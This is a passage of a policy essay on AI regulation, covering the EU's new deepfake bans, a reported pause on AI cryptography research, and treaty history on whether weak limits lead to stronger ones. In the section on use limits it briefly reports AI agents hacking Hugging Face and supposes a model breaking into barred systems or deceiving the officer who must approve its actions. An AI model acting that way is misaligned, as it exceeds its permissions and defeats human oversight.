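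In 2026 the EU added two practices to the list through a regulation adopted on 8 July, with effect from 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The new bans cover sexual deepfakes and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They affect "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. People were already using these apps, so the bans differ from those on systems that have not been built.

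Even so, almost nobody defended those products in public. Finland opposed adding new prohibitions, but its reason was that they might delay the rest of the law and give companies too little notice, according to comments published by the Council of the EU. Ireland supported a ban. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the text, called the ban a key part of Parliament's mandate.

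The same regulation postponed the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or decide who gets credit. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, gives the delay as 16 months for systems the Act lists by use and 12 months for those built into regulated products. The EU thus extended its bans to uses that few voters or companies would miss, while delaying rules that many ordinary businesses would have had to pay for. The new bans are still worth having, because a person is harmed when classmates pass around a fake nude of them, and the cost of preventing this falls mainly on those who profit from such images.

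### The request to pause work on cryptography

Encryption protects messages and payments by relying on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a reasonable time. In 2026 the leading AI companies found that their unreleased models were making unexpectedly fast progress on some of these problems, and they told the US National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute.

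The New York Times reported on 3 December that the US government had asked AI companies to pause AI-powered cryptography work. Three days later, Reuters cited unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all complied. The Reuters story, which Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), reported that Anthropic had been holding back since October and that Google's work had stopped in November. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had paused.

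The companies themselves announced no pause. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said the two companies had restricted access to their findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods. They were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also planned to move their own systems by mid-2027 to "post-quantum" encryption, which rests on different mathematics and does not share the weaknesses.

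On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). That could be true of AI as a whole even if the companies had stopped one line of research. The sources gave specific dates and companies, which makes it more likely that some pause happened, but no outsider can confirm how complete it was.

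If the companies did pause, they gave up research that earns them little, since customers don't pay for broken codes. Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to make such decisions because encryption was a "special case". Others lost more. One of Reuters' sources said the delay at Anthropic was nearly two months and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. If the gap in cryptography is similar, the pause has used up almost two thirds of it. Foreign cryptographers at American companies could find that the government had classified their work and barred them from seeing it.

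The security researcher Christopher Soghoian expects the effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research Americans cannot. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. In their statement, the companies similarly argue, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, and that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to replace what is broken. In the 1990s the American government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption and had to give up.

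The case for a pause is stronger than that history suggests. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the work from the companies, and China could not steal a method that had not been found. Once a method exists, eavesdroppers could also read encrypted messages they have stored for years, even if everyone then switches quickly to new encryption. A delay would have an unusually clear purpose, because the replacement encryption already exists and organizations mainly need time to install it. A few months without new attacks would cover much of the move that OpenAI and Anthropic have planned. But if a foreign laboratory finds the weaknesses independently, the pause will only have left defenders less sure which systems to replace first.

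The NSA is considering more permanent rules, according to Reuters' sources. The rules would require people in the AI industry to have security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see any significant code-breaking result first. VandeHei says the agency already examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. These secret reviews may have stopped more than any published limit on AI, but outsiders cannot tell what harm they prevented because nobody has explained the reasons for the decisions.

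### Which dangers a use limit can reach

Limits on use work best on organizations that operate openly and could lose a lot by breaking them. An employer that reads its workers' emotions has to install the system where they can see it, and a disgruntled employee can report it. A bank or a police force has lawyers who will warn against a fine of 7 percent of turnover. In the model, the chance of obedience, *s*, is high for such organizations because a breach is visible and expensive.

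Compliance is much less certain when the use is secret. Satellite images can reveal a data center, but not whether an intelligence agency inside it is sorting phone records or whether a missile system still waits for an officer's approval. The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The users with the most power to do harm are therefore often exempt from the law or able to break it without being detected.

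Criminals ignore limits on use, but rules for developers can sometimes constrain them. Classifiers that block requests for help with weapons or hacking work even on people who ignore the law, at least until they find a jailbreak. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, that protection is gone and only the law against the use remains.

Loss of control during development is a different problem, because nobody chooses the forbidden act. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes OpenAI's models as having "inadvertently" hacked Hugging Face in July. Hacking was already a crime, and OpenAI did not want its agents to commit it, so a longer list of forbidden uses would not have prevented the attack. Better containment might have prevented it, as might a rule against running such agents with the safeguards OpenAI had in place. The AI Act generally does not apply to research and testing before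 a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

A use limit can still reduce the damage if a model escapes human control. A system with no connection to nuclear forces cannot launch a missile directly, whatever its aims. This protection depends on security, since a capable enough model might break into systems it was barred from using or deceive the officer whose approval it needs.

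Banning a use of AI also does not make that use less tempting. In 2020, a government that wanted to read every citizen's messages would have needed an enormous staff. Each better model makes this cheaper, and a ban on the use leaves developers free to train the next model. A government that promises not to read everyone's messages while doing so is impractical will have to keep the same promise once it is easy.

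## Whether a weak first limit leads to a stronger one

Supporters of a limit that is easy to accept often defend it as a first step. A government that begins by tracking AI chips or banning a few uses gains inspectors, laws and regulatory habits, and can ask for more later. Critics reply that a weak limit uses up the political will needed for a strong one and lets people believe that somebody has dealt with the danger.

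The value of passing a weak limit first depends on how it changes the chance of a strict one. In the model from the first section, the strict limit had a safety value of $120 billion, and the weak one, which rarely binds, had a value of $12 billion. Suppose the strict limit has a 20 percent chance of passing in a few years if the weak one doesn't pass. That chance is worth 0.2 × 120 = $24 billion. Passing the weak limit now secures $12 billion, and replacing it later with the strict one would add $108 billion. If the weak limit raises the chance of replacement to 40 percent, the total is 12 + 0.4 × 108, or about $55 billion. If it lowers the chance to 5 percent, the total is about $17 billion, and people would have been safer without the weak limit even though everyone obeyed it.

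### The case for starting low

In *On Compliance*, the legal scholars Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that it is often sensible to begin with a treaty weak enough for the most reluctant country to accept, though activists in every field complain about such treaties. They say countries start with weak obligations and strengthen them as they gain experience. In 1979, for example, a group of countries agreed only to cooperate on air pollution that crosses borders. They added limits on sulfur dioxide in 1985 and on nitrogen oxides after that.

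Chayes and Chayes give several reasons why a weak treaty might change what governments do later. Preparing for negotiations makes ministries study the problem, and they sometimes discover interests they had not recognized. Once a government has signed, its officials follow the rule by default, because reopening every decision takes time, and anyone who proposes a breach has to win the argument. Breaches often result from vague wording, a shortage of money or staff, or the years it takes to change an industry. On this view, countries that fail to comply mostly need clearer rules and practical help, and threats do little good.

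When AI companies wrote their first safety policies, they hired people to test for dangerous capabilities, and lawmakers then drew on the policies. The testing continued, but Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause, which was the hardest part of its commitment.

### Good compliance with easy treaties

Downs and colleagues, who compared easy treaties to easy orchestral pieces, were answering this school of thought. They accept that punishment is rare but think this is because most treaties require so little that nobody gains much by cheating.

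One way to check is to look at treaties with demanding limits. Arms control scholars describe the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s as the most ambitious agreement of its kind and the one with the most violations. Some ships were simply too big, which unclear wording cannot explain. The treaty let countries convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American carriers came closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent.

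The Mediterranean countries reached consensus on a plan against pollution by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution increased. The nuclear treaties of the 1970s also required little, and SALT II would have let the superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. Deeper cuts followed in the START treaty of 1991, but the Soviet political system was collapsing by then, so the earlier treaties may have contributed little to them.

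Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged roughly 3 to 30 times the legal amount. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water, and nearly all owners complied although the tanks were expensive. Inspectors could see the tanks, which supports the scholars who stress openness. But ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost the owner some $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues doubt that openness would have been enough without that penalty.

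Chayes and Chayes argued that sanctions are expensive, hard to organize and of doubtful effect. This criticism is fair for trade embargoes, but it applies much less to a port official who refuses to let a ship leave. Governments can also combine sanctions with negotiation. The European Commission usually negotiates with a member state that breaks EU law before it asks the Court of Justice for a fine.

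*Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) describes a later, larger test of the argument. Downs and his colleagues scored 50 environmental agreements on how much they had changed countries' behavior and on how strongly they provided for enforcement. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only nonbinding arbitration. The agreements that changed behavior the most also tended to have the strongest enforcement (a correlation of 0.74). Downs calls the scale crude, and the correlation does not prove that enforcement caused the change. Governments may add penalties only to agreements they already intend to keep.

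The survey also compared two ways of starting an agreement. Fourteen agreements began as supporters of the gradual approach recommend, with wide membership, soft duties, near-unanimous voting and no real penalties. Seven began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, and admitted others later. The median strict agreement was 53 percent deeper than the median soft one, and nearly a third of the soft agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. The strict agreements also roughly quadrupled their membership on average, so starting strict did not permanently keep other countries out.

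Seven agreements is a small sample, and governments may have started with strict agreements where the problem was easier. Still, the survey suggests that a typical weak agreement is less likely to become strong than a small strict one is to gain many members. Downs adds that a small agreement is useful only if its members can achieve a lot without the countries that stay out. The members of a frontier AI treaty could not do that without the United States or China.

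### Broad and shallow, or narrow and deep

The economist Scott Barrett predicted in 1994 that environmental agreements would have either many members who promise little or a few who promise a lot. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports that climate negotiators have confirmed this "with depressing regularity." The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission cuts for only 37 countries, while the 195 signatories of the Paris Agreement of 2015 choose their own targets. But Barrett's *Consensus Treaties* (2002) shows when a "broad but shallow" treaty leaves all the countries involved better off than a "narrow but deep" one.

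In a simple model from *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024), an agreement has *m* member countries, and each gives weight *w* to the others' interests when it decides how much to contribute. A weight of 1 produces a fully ambitious agreement. Each member contributes *w*(*m* − 1) units, and joining is better than staying out as long as *m* is no more than 1 + 2/*w*. A lower *w*, meaning a less ambitious agreement, therefore attracts more members. In the largest agreement that countries will join, each member contributes 2 units whatever the value of *w*, so the total rises with the number of members.

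The table applies these formulas to a world with plenty of possible members and to worlds where only five or two countries matter:

| Ambition (*w*) | Most members that will join | Total contribution, many countries | Total, five countries | Total, two countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 42 | 2 | 0.2 |

In the model, the least ambitious agreement achieves the most when there are many countries, but when there are only two, lowering ambition reduces what members do without attracting new ones. Climate change involves many countries, while most frontier AI developers are in the United States or China. This result therefore supports a demanding agreement between those two over a modest one among 190 countries. However, the model assumes that countries are identical, and an American government that believes it is far ahead may refuse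 terms that an equal would accept.

### How the ozone treaty tightened

The ozone treaties are the best example of a weak start that led to a strong limit. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, countries promised only to cooperate on research and policy. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required them to halve their consumption of CFCs from 1986 levels by the end of the century. In June 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000 and to control other chemicals too, and in 1992 the richer countries brought their own deadline forward to 1996.

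Better science and cheaper substitutes explain much of why governments later tightened the Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs. Researchers had found the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and soon after the protocol was signed they had strong evidence that CFCs were causing it. Producers had meanwhile developed replacements, so firms such as DuPont stood to gain from a phase-out that made everyone switch. Downs thinks such changes in technology and prices usually explain why governments come to want stricter limits, and that talking to each other explains much less. Satellites similarly helped arms control by reducing the need for inspections on the ground.

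But the protocol also had machinery that let countries act on the news quickly. From 1990 they had to review the limits at least every four years, using reports from panels of experts. If they could not all agree, a two-thirds majority whose members accounted for at least half of consumption could tighten the cuts for everyone, and governments did not have to ratify the change. (Adding a new chemical did require ratification.)

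The protocol also gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with those that stayed out. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later stopped selling to them. They extended the import ban to goods containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund helped to pay for the change. Their need for help was clear four years after the signing, when only about half the members had fully reported their consumption. Most of the others were developing countries without the necessary expertise.

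Downs and colleagues used the Montreal Protocol as an example of a shallow treaty, quoting Barrett's 1994 view that it may have achieved little more than countries would have done anyway. Barrett later listed it in *Environment and Statecraft* among the few environmental treaties that succeed. The two judgments are easier to reconcile if one separates the 1987 cuts, which were modest and cost the leading countries little, from the protocol's strict rules on membership and on reviewing and changing the cuts.

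Countries that adopt only modest limits, without a way to enforce them, should expect less progress toward stronger ones. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that tighter emission limits alone would not have made the Kyoto Protocol effective. A new treaty would also have to enforce participation and compliance, perhaps through trade restrictions. Because strong trade restrictions might lack credibility and legitimacy, he recommends separate but linked agreements on individual gases.

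### Thirty-three years between two test bans

The parties to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere but underground said they wanted to go further, but they did not agree on a comprehensive ban until 1996. The early treaty may have slowed the later one. Most people had little reason to think about the tests once they moved underground, but the weapons laboratories still had a strong interest in defending them.

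The 1963 treaty had no scheduled review, and any amendment needed the consent of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. In January 1991 a group of countries without nuclear weapons used the amendment procedure to hold a conference on extending the ban to underground tests. The United States and Britain opposed the change, and either could have blocked it alone. Under a voting rule like the one in the ozone treaty, the other parties could at least have put pressure on them.

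By 1996 the Cold War was over and the American laboratories were building computer simulations to replace much of what they had learned from nuclear tests. As with CFCs, a stricter limit became possible once those with the most to lose had a substitute. But the comprehensive test ban has never taken effect, because 44 named countries must ratify it first and several, including the United States and China, have not.

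### Whether a mild measure uses up support

The history of the test bans cannot show whether people relaxed because of the 1963 treaty or would have lost interest anyway. Behavioral scientists tested the general worry that a first measure makes people relax in six experiments on about 4,400 people, most of them recruited online. They described a tax of $40 per ton of carbon emissions and a much milder "nudge", in which electricity companies would enroll customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out.

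In the first experiment, 201 people were asked to imagine that they were policymakers. Of those who could only accept or reject the tax, 70 percent accepted it. Others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55 percent of them chose the tax, alone or with the nudge. They could have chosen both just as easily, so the option of a nudge seems to have made the tax feel less necessary.

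A second experiment tested whether people simply dislike adopting two policies at once. Offering the energy nudge cut support for the carbon tax from 45 to 26 percent, while offering a nudge on retirement savings left it at about 44 percent. People apparently felt less need for the tax only when the nudge addressed the same problem.

The effect also appeared among people trained in policy, in a survey of 641 graduates of a public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs that influenced policy. Of those who considered the tax first, 76 percent supported it, compared with 59 percent of those who considered the nudge first. Across the climate experiments, the average effect was 0.3 standard deviations, or about 15 percentage points when opinion is evenly split. Some of the individual drops in support were small enough to be due to chance.

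Two kinds of information removed the effect. In the last experiment, 60 percent of people supported the tax after considering the nudge. Support rose to 72 percent among people told how little the nudge would reduce total emissions, and to 73 percent among people told that the government could use the tax revenue to cut other taxes. About four in five people supported the nudge in either case, so telling people how little it would do did not make it noticeably less popular.

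These studies used imaginary decisions about climate and pensions and measured opinion within minutes, so they cannot show what happens after inspectors have enforced a weak law for ten years. Researchers could adapt the design to AI by asking one group about a compute ceiling and another about the same ceiling alongside a voluntary reporting scheme. If the results carried over, a ban on sexual deepfakes would probably not reduce support for limits on superintelligence, because most people would see them as different problems, but a vague industry agreement on superintelligence might reduce it. Supporters of a mild AI limit could lower that risk by saying plainly how little it does, as the AI Futures Project did when it welcomed Amodei's waiting period but called for a much longer halt.

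### Features that favor tightening

Monitoring from the start makes deeper limits possible later. In one of Harstad's models, each country keeps to an agreement because the others will abandon it for good if they catch a breach. Suppose each government values next year's benefits at 90 percent of this year's. If the chance of detecting a breach is 1 in 50 each year, the deepest cut countries will keep to is about 31 percent of the ideal cut. That rises to 62 percent at 1 in 20, and to the full cut at 1 in 9. Governments that begin tracking AI chips under a weak limit could therefore make a strong one workable.

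Review dates can discourage early investment. Harstad points out that a country that has already invested in clean energy can cut emissions cheaply, so negotiators will ask it to cut more in the next round. If it expects this, it invests less. An AI company might likewise spend less on safeguards if it expected regulators to respond by demanding more of it than of its rivals. A schedule of cuts fixed in advance avoids the problem, but nobody knows today what the right limit will be in ten years. The ozone treaty combined a fixed schedule with reviews at which members could speed it up.

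The main AI proposals differ in what they provide for checking and changing the limit:

| Proposal | Checks from the start | Who could tighten the limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's compute threshold | Developers notify the European Commission | The Commission |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | Chip tracking and inspectors | The head of the technical body for 30 days, then the United States and China together |
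| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Public testers examine models | AI safety institutes |
| Amodei's waiting period | Evaluators working inside companies | A government agency |
| OpenAI's agreed thresholds | Not specified | Developers, by agreement |

Scher and colleagues' draft has the most thorough monitoring and, like the ozone treaty, puts countries that stay out at a disadvantage. But it also gives the United States and China each a veto over lasting changes, similar to the vetoes in the 1963 test ban. OpenAI's thresholds are meant to loosen as safety methods improve, so nothing in the proposal would lead to a stricter limit.

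Automatic steps are the rarest feature. The closest example is annawang's version of the waiting period, which would start at 10 days of testing and might rise to 90. Compute ceilings need such steps more than the ozone treaty did, because a fixed ceiling gets weaker as training methods improve, while a ton of CFCs does the same damage every year. Every delay in the negotiations therefore helps those who want a weaker ceiling.

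Frequent review does not by itself make a limit stricter. Anthropic has revised its safety policy many times since 2023, and because it alone decides what to change, it was able to drop its promise to pause. A review is more likely to tighten a limit if the stricter number takes effect unless the members vote to block it, and if the party with the most to lose cannot block it alone.
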